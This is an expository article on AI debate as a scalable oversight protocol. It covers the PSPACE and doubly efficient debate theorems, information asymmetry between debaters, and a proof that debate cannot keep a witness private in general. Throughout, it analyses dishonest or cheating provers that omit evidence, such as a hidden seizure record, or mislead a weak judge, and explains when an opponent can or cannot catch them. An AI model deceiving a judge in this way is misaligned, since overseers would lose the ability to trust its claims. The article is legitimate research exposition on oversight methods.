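# Information asymmetry and refutation in AI debate

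## How debate lets a weaker judge check a claim, and who knows what

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a less capable model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. They were concerned that a common way of training AI systems, having people rate their behaviour, becomes unreliable once the behaviour is too complicated for the raters to follow. A second system, about as capable as the first, could point out what the raters had missed. Researchers still pursue the proposal. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, treat it as one possible solution for systems that match or exceed human abilities, and list the assumptions it would need.

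Debate depends on refutation. When one debater states something false, the other has to show the judge a specific error that the judge can check. That takes information as well as skill, and the debaters do not always have the same information.

### The game

In the simplest version, both debaters receive the same question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to let the other's mistakes pass. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate each time.

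Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought about passports, but learned the relevant facts because each debater had a motive to bring up whatever hurt the other. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything that bears on the choice, and a debater who abandons that line (if Alice suddenly switched to Hawaii, say) loses. Go is similar. An amateur who could not evaluate any one move can still count the score at the end, and a single game between strong players is evidence about all the games they might have played.

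The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," but leaves open whether this is true in any particular setting, which is an empirical question. If it is true, honesty is the winning strategy and training should push both debaters towards it. Beth Barnes, who ran trial debates between people at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP in 2021 that a debate transcript is evidence for the winner's answer only if we assume that the loser played reasonably and raised the criticisms that mattered. A win over a weak or ill-informed opponent therefore gives the judge little evidence that the answer is right.

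### Fit to work at heights

One example from *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) can illustrate all the standard terms theorists use for this setting. An AI system reads an employee's confidential medical records and certifies that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer has to decide whether to accept the certificate. The employee should not have to hand over the records, and the employer could not settle the question by reading them anyway, because that takes a physician's judgement.

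One AI system, the *prover*, defends the certificate, and a second, the *opponent*, disputes it. The employer is the *judge*, which theory papers usually call the verifier. The physician acts as an *oracle*, an outside source of answers that a computation can consult but not inspect. The medical records are the *witness*, the data that make the claim true and let someone check it.

Call the published certificate *x*, the records *w* and the physician *f*. A checking procedure *D* reads the certificate and the records, asks the physician the necessary medical questions, and outputs 1 if the answers support the certificate. The prover claims that there is some *w* for which *D*<sup>*f*</sup>(*x*, *w*) = 1. The certificate must identify whose records are at issue, since otherwise any healthy person's records would serve as a witness.

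A good debate protocol gives two guarantees. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the judge with high probability, whatever the opponent does. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, an honest opponent gets the judge to reject it with high probability, whatever the prover does. Soundness therefore depends on an honest opponent, and Chiesa and colleagues describe relying on one honest debater as a strong assumption.

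Suppose the employee had a seizure last spring and the prover certifies them as fit for work anyway. An opponent who has the file quotes the neurologist's letter. The judge then asks the physician one question, whether someone with a recent seizure may work on scaffolding, and rejects the certificate when the physician says no. Neither the judge nor the physician had to read the whole file, but the opponent needed access to it to quote the letter.

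The purpose of a debate is to save work. In a May 2025 post, Geoffrey Irving, now at the UK AI Security Institute, described the theory's usual starting point: a procedure with access to human judgement that would give a safe answer if run in full, but that takes too many resources to run. Here, that procedure would be a physician working through every page of the file and every medical question it raises. Debate skips most of these steps but inherits the procedure's faults. If the physician is systematically wrong about seizures, an honest opponent has no better judge to appeal to.

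### What the PSPACE result claims

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to study how hard a question a debate could settle in theory. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

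Working alone, *H* can settle the problems in the class P. If one AI system may hand it a piece of evidence *x*, it can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check though perhaps very slow to find. Now add an opponent who replies with *y*. Alice wins a question *q* when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when she has some statement that survives every possible reply. More turns add more alternations of "there exists" and "for all". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches the class PSPACE: every problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needed exponentially many steps.

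Counting primes shows how a weak judge can check a claim that it couldn't check alone. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers of up to *n* binary digits, far too many to test one by one. Alice states how many of them are prime, and how many of those primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the two half counts must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about *n* rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only has to add and subtract, and Alice can win only if her original total was true.

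The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a fast judge before whom the correct answer wins, provided that both sides play optimally. Optimal play is a large assumption, because Bob must always find the false half. He can do so in the model because his computing power is unlimited. The model's judge has limited computing power but never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. According to the lay summary published alongside the paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), training is not guaranteed to produce optimal play or correct statements. The theorem also does not specify how much work the judge must do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures that work by the minimum number of bits of the debate that a judge must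 inspect to decide correctly.

The theorem also assumes, less obviously, that the game is one of perfect information, like chess. Bob chooses *y* knowing the question and everything Alice has said, and Alice has no evidence that Bob hasn't seen. So the result, as it stands, doesn't apply to an opponent who must dispute a medical certificate without the records.

### Why the result must hold for any oracle

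The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a fast verifier who asks random questions can check a single prover's claims about any PSPACE problem, even if the prover is dishonest. A second debater therefore seems unnecessary if the aim is only to reach PSPACE. But the proof requires access to the individual steps of the computation, because it rewrites each logical step as arithmetic on polynomials and then evaluates those polynomials at points that correspond to no actual input.

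A physician's judgement does not fit into that scheme. She can say whether a patient with a given history may climb a ladder, but the algebra also requires the value of her judgement at points between "yes" and "no". She cannot give those values, and nobody can compute them for her because nobody can write her judgement out as a formula. The same is true of human judgement in general, since people can answer questions but we cannot inspect the rule by which they answer.

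For this reason theorists want results about oversight to *relativize*, meaning that they remain true when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because with a randomly chosen oracle, interactive proofs with a single prover no longer cover everything in PSPACE. The debate result does, since its proof is little more than the alternating game itself, and the game works the same way when the judge's procedure includes a call to the physician. This is the main theoretical argument for having two debaters.

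The argument has exceptions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that one prover is enough if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, or if the computation is robust, meaning that a small fraction of wrong oracle answers would not change its output. Many tasks may be robust in this sense, but a fitness certificate probably is not, because one answer about one seizure can reverse it. Relativizing is also only a minimum requirement. The oracle represents the opacity of human judgement, but the debaters' own limits, including what they have and have not seen, need separate treatment.

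### Gaps that debate bridges and gaps that threaten it

Debate exists because the debaters know more than the judge. In 2018 AI systems outclassed people on few tasks, so Irving and colleagues proposed imitating this gap by showing the debaters something the judge could not see, which replaced "thinks better" with "knows more", in their phrase. OpenAI compared this to expert witnesses in front of a jury, where the jurors lack the expertise but may still be able to tell which expert has the better argument.

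Debaters can show the judge small excerpts from material too large to read, but only if the excerpts are guaranteed to be genuine. According to the 2018 paper, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Some knowledge is also hard to show a judge. Barnes told Filan that debate works poorly for a rule of thumb supported only by its fit to all of a model's training data, because checking it would mean going back through the data.

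Gaps between the debaters raise a different problem, because they affect whether the opponent can refute anything. Irving and colleagues noted that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute. Their remedy was to use the same trained model for both sides. This equalises ability but not information, because two copies of a model know different things as soon as one reads a file that the other has not.

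| Gap between the debaters | In the fitness case | Effect on refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld data | The prover has the medical records and the opponent has only the certificate | The opponent cannot quote the entry that contradicts the certificate |
| Unseen messages | One copy of the prover answers a question without seeing what another copy answered | The copies cannot adjust their stories to each other, which can help the opponent |
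| Private reasoning | The prover noticed the seizure and chose to leave it out | The opponent sees the certificate but not the choice, and may not suspect an omission |
| Knowledge of where a flaw lies | Both have a file of 900 pages, and only the prover knows which page matters | The opponent may run out of time before finding the page |
| Unequal ability | The prover understands a drug interaction that the opponent does not | The opponent reads the false statement and does not recognise it as false |

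People want some of these five gaps. Barnes regarded unseen messages as one of the more promising tools available. A copy of a debater is saved early in the debate and questioned later, and it has to keep a consistent story without knowing how the story has changed since. Withheld data protects the employee. Chiesa and colleagues point out that if both debaters receive the records, a dishonest one can pass them to the employer. If only the prover receives them, the opponent has to work without the evidence, and Chiesa and colleagues prove that in general the records cannot be hidden from both the opponent and the judge. The question is which of these gaps can exist while the opponent still catches false claims.

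## Refutation when both debaters hold the same data

The 2018 debate model gives both sides unlimited computing power. This makes the proofs simple, but an honest debater may have to follow a computation through exponentially many steps, which no real system can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023; ICML 2024) avoids this problem by considering only tasks that a person could check completely given enough time. In its debates, the honest side does little more work than it would need to answer the question alone. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debaters run in polynomial time and that the judge works much faster still.

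In these debates, both sides start with the same information: the question *x*, the full text of the checking procedure *D*, and access to the oracle *f*. For language models, *D* would be a set of instructions in ordinary language and *f* would be human judgement. A debater consults the oracle by using what it learned in training to predict what a person would answer. When the judge consults the oracle, a person has to answer, so only the judge's questions take human time.

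### A written record and one disputed step

Suppose *D* takes *T* steps on the question *x*, and the prover claims that it accepts, meaning *D*<sup>*f*</sup>(*x*) = 1. The debate then runs as follows.

1. The prover writes out a complete record of the run, with the result of every step.
2. The opponent runs *D* as well, compares the results, and names one step that the prover got wrong, together with the earlier entries on which that step depends.
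3. The judge reads those entries and carries out that one step, asking the oracle if the step calls for it. If the result matches the record, the prover wins. Otherwise the opponent wins.

If the claim is false, the true run ends in rejection while the prover's record ends in acceptance. At least one entry in the record must fail to follow from the entries it depends on, because otherwise the record would match the true run. The opponent finds such an entry at the first point where the record differs from the true run. Later differences may not expose an error, since a step can follow correctly from an earlier mistake, as when a bookkeeper carries a wrong subtotal forward and adds to it correctly. If the claim is true, the honest prover writes down the true run, and any step the opponent names passes.

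The prover must finish the record before the opponent picks a step to challenge. Otherwise, the prover could fill in the entries after hearing the challenge and would only have to make that one step look right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any task that *D* decides in *T* steps, each honest debater needs O(*T* log *T*) time, and the judge needs O(*l* log *T*) time and asks the oracle O(1) questions, a number that does not grow with *T*. Here *l* is the length of a question to the oracle, and O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". The side with the correct answer wins every time. The logarithms arise because writing down a position in a record of *T* entries takes about log *T* binary digits, or about 20 for a record of a million steps.

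The paper classifies this protocol as debate with cross-examination, which it defines to include both questioning separate copies of a debater and letting the judge read selected parts of the transcript. Only selective reading matters here. Separate copies are used when the oracle's answers are random.

### Why honest work stays polynomial

In the prime-counting debate, an honest debater has to know how many primes lie among exponentially many numbers. In the doubly efficient protocol, the honest prover and the honest opponent each run *D* once. The prover records its run, and the opponent looks for the first place where that record differs from its own run. If *D* takes polynomially many steps, so do both debaters.

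Unlimited computation lets the dishonest side choose more carefully which false record to write, but every false record contains a step that fails the check, and a single run of *D* is enough to find it. For these tasks, one can therefore prove the founding claim of debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The theorem applies only to tasks where the debaters can produce a chain of reasoning, possibly a very long one, that careful human analysis could have checked from end to end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a language model that drafts laws or contracts. A lawyer could read every passage, but paying one to do so for every training example would be far too expensive. Skimming could miss small errors with large consequences, and the paper cites a misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million. With debate, a human rater would see a small, fixed number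 of sentences however long the contract was. The theorem does not apply to arguments that the honest debater cannot recheck in the time it has.

A second protocol in the paper does not need the full record. The prover states everything the machine holds in memory at the midpoint of the computation. The opponent says which half of the run is false, and the prover then gives the memory state at the midpoint of that half. After about log *T* rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it. An honest opponent has to recompute at most *T* steps in the first round, half as many in the next, and so on, for a total of less than 2*T*. The judge reads each midpoint state, so it takes O(*S* log *T*) time, where *S* is the amount of memory the computation uses. This suits long computations that need little memory. The best method with one prover that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite takes time proportional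 to *S*<sup>2</sup>, up to logarithmic factors, even without an oracle.

### Announcing the witness

Many claims worth checking, like the fitness certificate, are claims that a witness *w* exists. The protocol for such claims adds an opening move in which the prover announces *w*. The debate then proceeds as before, with *x* and *w* as the input, and uses essentially the same resources.

Finding *w* may take enormous effort, which the theorem does not count because it assumes that an honest prover already has a valid witness. The opponent doesn't have to search. If the claim is false, no witness exists, so any candidate the prover announces will fail the check. The opponent only has to refute that candidate, without showing that all the others would fail too.

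Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a researcher who asks a model whether caffeine improves learning in college students. If the researcher supplies a plan for reviewing the studies, that plan is the procedure *D*. If the researcher asks only the question, the model must come up with a plan and justify it, and the plan and its justification together are the witness. *D* then consists of checking each step of the plan against its justification and carrying the plan out. An opponent who disputes the result can examine the entire plan.

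In the fitness case, the prover would open the debate by reading the employee's medical records into the transcript. The employer might read only the neurologist's letter about the seizure, but would have the whole file. Chiesa and colleagues warn of a leak when both debaters hold the records. Here the leak requires no misbehaviour, because the honest prover discloses the file by following the rules.

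Announcing the witness equalises the debaters' information only if the file is genuine and complete, and the guarantee covers only what *D* tests. A prover could leave out the neurologist's letter and announce the rest. An opponent who sees only the announced file would find nothing wrong with it, unless *D* includes a test that would expose the gap, such as comparing the file with the clinic's list of appointments.

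### A log of 1,000 expenses

Suppose a company's expense log has 1,000 entries, and deciding whether an entry is valid takes a human ruling, for example on whether a dinner was with a client or for someone's birthday. The prover claims that 941 entries are valid, but the true number is 940.

Both debaters have the log, and they narrow the dispute as in the prime-counting debate. The prover says that 471 of the first 500 entries are valid and 470 of the last 500. The opponent has predicted how a person would rule on each entry and counted 470 in each half, so it disputes the first half. The prover then splits those 500 entries into two groups of 250 and states a count for each, and the opponent again picks the one that is too high. Each step roughly halves the disputed group, so after ten steps the dispute is down to entry 318, a birthday dinner that the prover counted as valid. The judge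 looks at the receipt and rules on the entry.

The opponent's thousand predictions replace a thousand human rulings. This reduction in human rulings is the one the theorem describes, and it depends on the opponent having the log.

Without the log, the opponent sees only the prover's numbered list of verdicts, 941 valid and 59 invalid, and none of the receipts. If it challenges one entry at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the false one. Repeatedly halving the list doesn't help, because the opponent can only guess which half contains the error, and the chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Challenging more entries improves its chances only in proportion to the number of rulings the judge is willing to make.

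| Method | Human rulings | Chance of exposing the false entry |
|---|---|---|
| The judge audits the whole log | 1,000 | Certain |
| An opponent with the log names the entry | 1 | Certain, if it predicts the rulings correctly |
| An opponent without the log challenges one entry at random | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| An opponent without the log challenges 500 different entries at random | 500 | 1 in 2 |

An opponent without the data can therefore offer only a spot check, which the judge could carry out alone. Spot checks work well when a false claim requires many false entries. If the prover had to falsify 100 of the 1,000 entries, each random challenge would have a one in ten chance of finding a false one, and 22 challenges would catch the lie about 90% of the time. The protocols for robust computations in *How to Avoid Debate* rely on spot checks of this kind. In the version that needs the fewest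 questions, the judge asks a number proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of answers that can be wrong without changing the result. But a single wrong ruling changes an exact count, so here ε would have to be below one in a thousand, and 1/ε would exceed the number of entries in the log.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can avoid this problem for every computation. As *How to Avoid Debate* explains their result, if the outcome depends on many unpredictable oracle answers all being right, a judge facing one prover has to check them all. An informed opponent is most valuable in these cases, where one wrong answer in a thousand changes the outcome.

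### How little of the debate the judge must read

The 2023 theorem counts the questions that the judge asks people, while *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, counts the bits that the judge reads. For a yes-or-no question about *n* bits of data, the paper defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits, from the data and the transcript together, that a judge can read and still decide correctly whenever the debater with the right answer plays well. The length of the debate is not counted.

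Their upper bound again uses a written record. One debater writes down the value of every gate in a Boolean circuit, a network of AND and OR gates, that computes the answer from the data. The other either accepts the record or names a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. In a circuit of *s* gates, the judge reads log<sub>2</sub> *s* bits to learn which gate is in dispute, then one bit for the gate's value and two for its inputs. The total is log<sub>2</sub> *s* + 3, or about 23 bits for a million gates. This reduces how much the judge reads but makes the debate longer, because the record has to include every gate.

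No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> different positions. If the answer can depend on any of the *n* data bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so *k* must be at least log<sub>2</sub> *n*. A judge who reads at random and may be wrong up to a third of the time still needs at least log<sub>2</sub> *n* − 3 bits. The upper and lower bounds are so close that a slightly higher lower bound would be a new result about circuits. Proving that some problem in P needs log<sub>2</sub> *n* + 6 bits would show that it requires circuits of at least 8*n* gates, and the best such result known for an explicit problem is about 5*n*.

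The proof about random reading also shows that the judge must be able to inspect a piece of the genuine data, however well informed the debaters are, just as the judge of the expense log had to see the receipt. Two sets of data can differ in a single bit and have opposite answers. Suppose one debater argues for "no" exactly as an honest debater would if the first set were real, and the other argues for "yes" exactly as an honest debater would if the second were real. The transcript is then the same whichever set is real, and one of the debaters is honest either way, so the judge can tell which answer is right only by checking the differing bit.

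The main theorem of the 2026 paper is that the questions a judge can decide by reading O(log *n*) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, the class PSPACE with advice that depends only on the length of the input. This class contains everything that a debate of polynomial length can settle. In the proof, an ordinary debate takes place first. One debater then writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge checks only that step.

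Brown-Cohen and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they conclude that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, regardless of how complex the problem is. Twenty is the logarithm of a million, which is the lower bound, and the upper bound also depends on the size of the circuit that checks the debate. If the circuit had as many gates as the square of the input length, the formula would give 43 bits. This is still very little to read, but a bit is a poor measure of human effort, since a physician might need an hour to answer one yes-or-no question. The 2026 model contains no human oracle and assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open how questions to people would change the count, whether the bounds hold when the debaters are limited, and whether debates between language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

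### One honest debater who can redo the work

All these guarantees depend on one debater being honest and able to redo the work. If one debater makes a false claim and the other says nothing, or disputes a step that is correct, the judge finds no error and accepts the claim. The theorems do not cover debates in which both sides are dishonest.

*How to Avoid Debate* splits the assumption into three parts: the two systems must have the right incentives to debate, they must have the same computational abilities, and one of them must be truthful. It calls truthfulness the most worrying part. The objection about equal abilities applies better to the 2018 model than to doubly efficient debate, in which the dishonest debater can be stronger than the honest one by any margin. The honest debater needs only enough strength to run *D* once, plus the input, the witness if there is one, and a good idea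 of how the oracle would answer.

Requiring debaters to know how the oracle would answer is demanding. In the 2023 model, debaters predict human judgement exactly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems' ability. In the expense example, an opponent who wrongly expected a person to approve the birthday dinner would also count 941 valid entries and see nothing to dispute. The paper leaves open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough, and whether the method would still work if the judge answered some questions wrongly.

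The 2023 theorem strengthens the case that self-play will favour honesty, because the correct side now needs only polynomial time to carry out its winning strategy. As in the 2018 model, training may still fail to find that strategy. A failure would matter most after training, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to keep running the debate without a human judge. Users would then trust the prover's answer unless the opponent pointed out a flaw.

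A debater also has some freedom in how it wins, even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater's choice among acceptable statements can give the judge information unrelated to the question.

Training can improve an opponent's predictions and its incentives, but it cannot supply missing data. An opponent that has learned from many other cases how physicians rule on seizures still needs data about this employee to tell whether the employee had one.

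## Why data cannot stay hidden from the opponent in general

An opponent without the data can do little more than guess, yet the employee has good reason not to hand over the medical file. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no protocol can resolve this conflict for every computation that consults an oracle. Such a protocol would let the prover keep the file closed and still answer questions about it well enough to convince everyone that the certificate is correct. They prove the result first for a single prover facing a judge, then extend it to debate. The paper came out in October 2026, so other specialists have had little time to check it, but the main argument is short.

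### Two ways to define privacy

The meaning of privacy in a debate depends on who holds the witness at the start. If both debaters hold it and only the judge must not learn it, privacy is impossible in general, because a dishonest debater can reveal the witness to the judge, as in the fitness case. The score depends only on whom the judge believes, so a debater that expects to lose isn't penalized further for publishing the records, and losing the debate doesn't undo the leak.

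The alternative is to give the witness to the prover alone, leaving the opponent and the judge with only the certificate and access to the physician. The witness has to stay hidden from the two of them together, because they may cooperate. For example, the employer might be paying the company that runs the opponent. The prover still has to keep the secret, but it is the system that originally read the file.

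Chiesa and colleagues consider a weak form of privacy. They assume that the opponent and the judge both follow the protocol, and require only that the two cannot work out the witness afterwards from what they have seen. A malicious opponent or judge could also choose to follow the protocol, so any protocol that is safe against malicious participants is also safe against these well-behaved ones. If the weak guarantee is impossible, then every stronger guarantee is impossible too.

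### Witness hiding and zero knowledge

The modest guarantee is *witness hiding*. After the debate, someone gets the public claim, the full transcript, the opponent's and judge's random choices, and a limited amount of computing time. The debate is witness hiding if this person has only a small chance of producing a valid witness. Any valid witness counts, including different data that would pass the same check. The definition allows partial leaks, so a debate that disclosed the neurologist's letter and no other page might well be witness hiding, though the employee would probably not consider it private.

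*Zero knowledge* is far stricter: the exchange must reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim. The formal definition requires a *simulator*, a program that can produce a record of the exchange almost indistinguishable from a real one without having the witness. If a simulator exists, the judge learns nothing from the prover that it could not have produced alone.

Zero knowledge implies witness hiding whenever witnesses are hard to find from the claim alone. A zero-knowledge protocol has a simulator, which produces transcripts without using a witness. If someone could extract a witness from real transcripts, the same method would work on simulated ones. They could then find a witness without the prover, which contradicts the assumption that witnesses are hard to find. The implication can fail when witnesses are easy to find, but in that case the witness was not secret to begin with.

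Liang and Pandey's *Towards a Unified Approach to Black-Box Constructions of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* points out that existing general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs need the code of the program that checks the witness. Nobody has such code for a physician's judgement, and an earlier paper, Rosulek's *Must you know the code of f to securely compute f?* (2012), suggested that this might be a serious obstacle. It showed that one cannot prove in zero knowledge that a value is an output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse, without "knowing" the function's code. Chiesa and colleagues rule out even witness hiding, which is a weaker guarantee than zero knowledge.

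### A table with a row of zeros

A single computation on which every protocol fails is enough to show that no protocol works for every computation. Chiesa and colleagues use one from Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*. ROM stands for the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answer to each question is chosen independently at random and then never changes.

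Picture some of these coin tosses as a table with 2<sup>*m*</sup> rows and *m* columns. Each row has a label of *m* bits, and each entry is 0 or 1. To read the entry in row *w* and column *i*, one sends the oracle the label *w* followed by the number *i* and takes the first bit of the answer, written here as *f*(*w*, *i*). The checking procedure accepts a label *w* exactly when

*f*(*w*, *i*) = 0 for every *i* from 1 to *m*.

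The prover claims that some row of the table consists entirely of zeros. The label of such a row is the witness.

Checking a label takes *m* queries, but finding a good one without help is practically impossible once *m* is large. Each row is all zeros with probability 2<sup>−*m*</sup>, and reading one row gives no information about the others. When *m* = 100, a search through a trillion rows has less than a 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> chance of finding a row of zeros.

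A table with *m* = 3 has eight rows of three bits. Each row has a 1 in 8 chance of being all zeros, so the chance that no row is all zeros is (7/8)<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.34. For a table with *N* = 2<sup>*m*</sup> rows, the claim is false with probability (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which rises towards 1/e, about 0.368, as the table grows, and is above 0.36 once there are five columns. The claim is false for more than a third of large tables, so a judge who guesses will often be wrong.

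Chiesa and colleagues describe the table as a simplified version of checking a new drug. Each row label is a molecule's structure, each column is a laboratory test, and a zero means the molecule passed. The prover claims to have a molecule that passes every test. Anyone who wants the laboratory to run a test has to submit the molecule, which is the trade secret.

### The cheating prover

Suppose a protocol for this table, with one prover and one judge, is both complete and sound. A cheating prover with no witness can pick a row label at random and run the honest prover's program as if that label were a witness. Whenever the program queries the oracle about that row, the cheating prover changes the answer to a zero before passing it on. The program cannot detect the change, so it produces arguments exactly as it would with a real witness.

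Here is a table with three columns in which no row is all zeros. The cheating prover has picked row 101.

| Row label | Entries in the real table | Entries the honest program receives |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 001 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 010 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 011 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 100 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| **101** | **0 1 0** | **0 0 0** |
| 110 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 111 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |

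We compare two possible worlds. In the false world, the real table is the one in the middle column. No row is all zeros, so soundness requires the judge to reject. In the true world, the real table is the one on the right, the prover is honest, and 101 is a genuine witness, so completeness requires the judge to accept. The same program runs in both worlds and receives the same oracle answers, so if the judge sends it the same messages in both, it sends the judge the same messages too.

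Unlike the program, the judge queries the real oracle. The two real tables differ only in row 101. If the judge makes the same random choices in both worlds and never asks about row 101, it sees the same things and reaches the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them. A reliable judge therefore has to ask about row 101 in almost every run, and to do so it must write out the row's label, which is the witness in the true world.

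A judge who asks only about the first column of row 101 gets a zero in both worlds, so that question reveals the label without exposing the cheat. An entry of a random row is zero half the time, so the judge has to read several entries to be fairly sure, but the first query already reveals the whole label.

The judge can get the label only from the prover, because hitting the right row by luck is about as likely as finding a witness by blind search. Hiding the real label among decoys, say by sending 1,000 labels of which only one is good, would not help the prover. An eavesdropper could rerun the judge's program on the transcript, write down every row label in its queries, and check each labeled row until it found one that was all zeros. If the judge made *q* queries, this takes on the order of *q* × *m* further queries, so recovering the witness is not much harder than judging the claim.

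The cheating prover needs little computing power. It does the honest prover's work and also checks whether each query concerns the chosen row. The impossibility therefore holds even if the judge only has to withstand cheating provers that run in polynomial time, a weaker requirement than in the original debate models.

The proof also has to show that a random table still looks random after someone overwrites a row, because completeness only guarantees how a protocol performs on random tables. Chiesa and colleagues show that if one takes random tables with no row of zeros and overwrites a random row with zeros, the results are distributed exactly like random tables with exactly one row of zeros. The two kinds of table are almost equally common when the table is large. With three columns, 34% of tables have no row of zeros and 39% have exactly one, a ratio of 7 to 8. With 100 columns, the ratio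 is 1 − 2<sup>−100</sup>.

### How large the leak must be

The argument also gives a numerical result. Let α be the probability that the judge wrongly rejects an honest prover, β the probability that the judge wrongly accepts a cheating one, and ε the probability that someone can recover a witness from the exchange, with each probability taken over all random tables.

A fraction (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>*N*</sup> of tables have no row of zeros. Run the cheating prover on these. The judge accepts the cheat in at most β of all cases, and rejects in the matching true world in at most α. In all remaining cases the judge rejects in the false world and accepts in the true one. The judge must then have asked about the row that differs, so someone can recover the witness in the true world. This gives

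α + β + ε ≥ (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>*N*</sup> > 0.36,

where the last step holds for tables with at least five columns.

Suppose the judge makes each kind of mistake in only 1% of cases. For a large table, the chance of a leak, ε, must then be at least about 0.35. This chance is taken over all tables, including those with no witness to leak. The eavesdropper in the proof succeeds on tables with exactly one row of zeros, which make up about 37% of the total, so on these tables the witness leaks roughly 95% of the time.

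The bound leaves almost no room for improvement. A judge who accepts every claim without looking keeps the data perfectly secret, so ε is practically zero, and α is zero as well. This judge is wrong whenever the claim is false, so β is (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>*N*</sup>, or more than a third of the tables.

Giving the judge more time does not help. Barbara and colleagues had used the same table to show that a single prover cannot always make checking fast, but the 2026 theorem holds even if the judge takes much longer than the checking procedure itself, as long as the time stays polynomial. An employer who spends an extra week to protect the employee's privacy gains nothing if the computation is like the table.

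### Folding the opponent into the judge

Debate gives the judge a helper, who makes fast checking possible where a single prover cannot. Chiesa and colleagues show that any private debate can be turned into a private protocol with a single prover, so the helper brings no similar gain in privacy.

The new judge runs the opponent's program itself. It passes the opponent's messages to the prover, and at the end it applies the old judge's rule to the transcript. The judge can do this because the opponent has no private information. The judge and the opponent both know the public claim and can query the oracle. If the opponent held the medical file, a judge without the file could not run the opponent's side of the debate.

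The new protocol has all the properties of the debate:

- It is complete, because the honest prover wins the debate against every opponent, including the honest one that the new judge is running.
- It is sound, because the honest opponent defeats any cheating prover.
- It is witness hiding if the debate was, because the new judge knows exactly what the opponent and the old judge knew between them.

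A witness-hiding debate about the table would therefore give a witness-hiding protocol with one prover, which the previous argument rules out. The same lower bound on the sum of errors applies to debate. For example, no debate with an efficient prover, opponent and judge can keep the rates of wrong rejection, wrong acceptance and witness leakage down to one in ten each on a large table, because they would total 0.3, which is below 0.36.

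This explains why an opponent helps with speed but not with secrecy. The new judge is slow because it also does the opponent's work, and the theorem of Barbara and colleagues rules out only fast judges, so doubly efficient debate can exist. Secrecy depends on what the opponent and the judge together see, and moving work from one to the other does not change that.

Chiesa and colleagues disclose that they wrote the proof about the table themselves, and that a human-guided AI drafted the proof for debate, which they then modified and checked. The debate proof is about a page long and uses nothing more advanced than the three comparisons above, so readers can easily check it.

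### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem shows that data cannot stay hidden in some computations, but not that this is true of all of them. The table is an extreme case, because every question to the oracle contains the entire witness. Some real checks are like this. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of asking whether a molecule binds to its target, which reveals the molecule's whole structure. The fitness certificate is less extreme, because when the employer asks the physician whether someone with a recent seizure may work on scaffolding, the question reveals one fact out of 900 pages.

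How much this difference helps depends on the questions. Suppose the physician could write down in advance 40 general questions about types of patient, and the certificate depended only on the file and the answers to those questions. The employer could then ask the physician all 40 without knowing anything about this employee. Checking the file against the known answers would be an ordinary computation, which ordinary zero-knowledge proofs can handle. This is an inference from how the proof works, not a result stated in the paper. It also assumes that the physician's judgment can be broken down into general questions. If the physician's opinion depends on how the seizure, the medication and the patient's sleep combine, the useful questions become more specific, and each one reveals more of the file.

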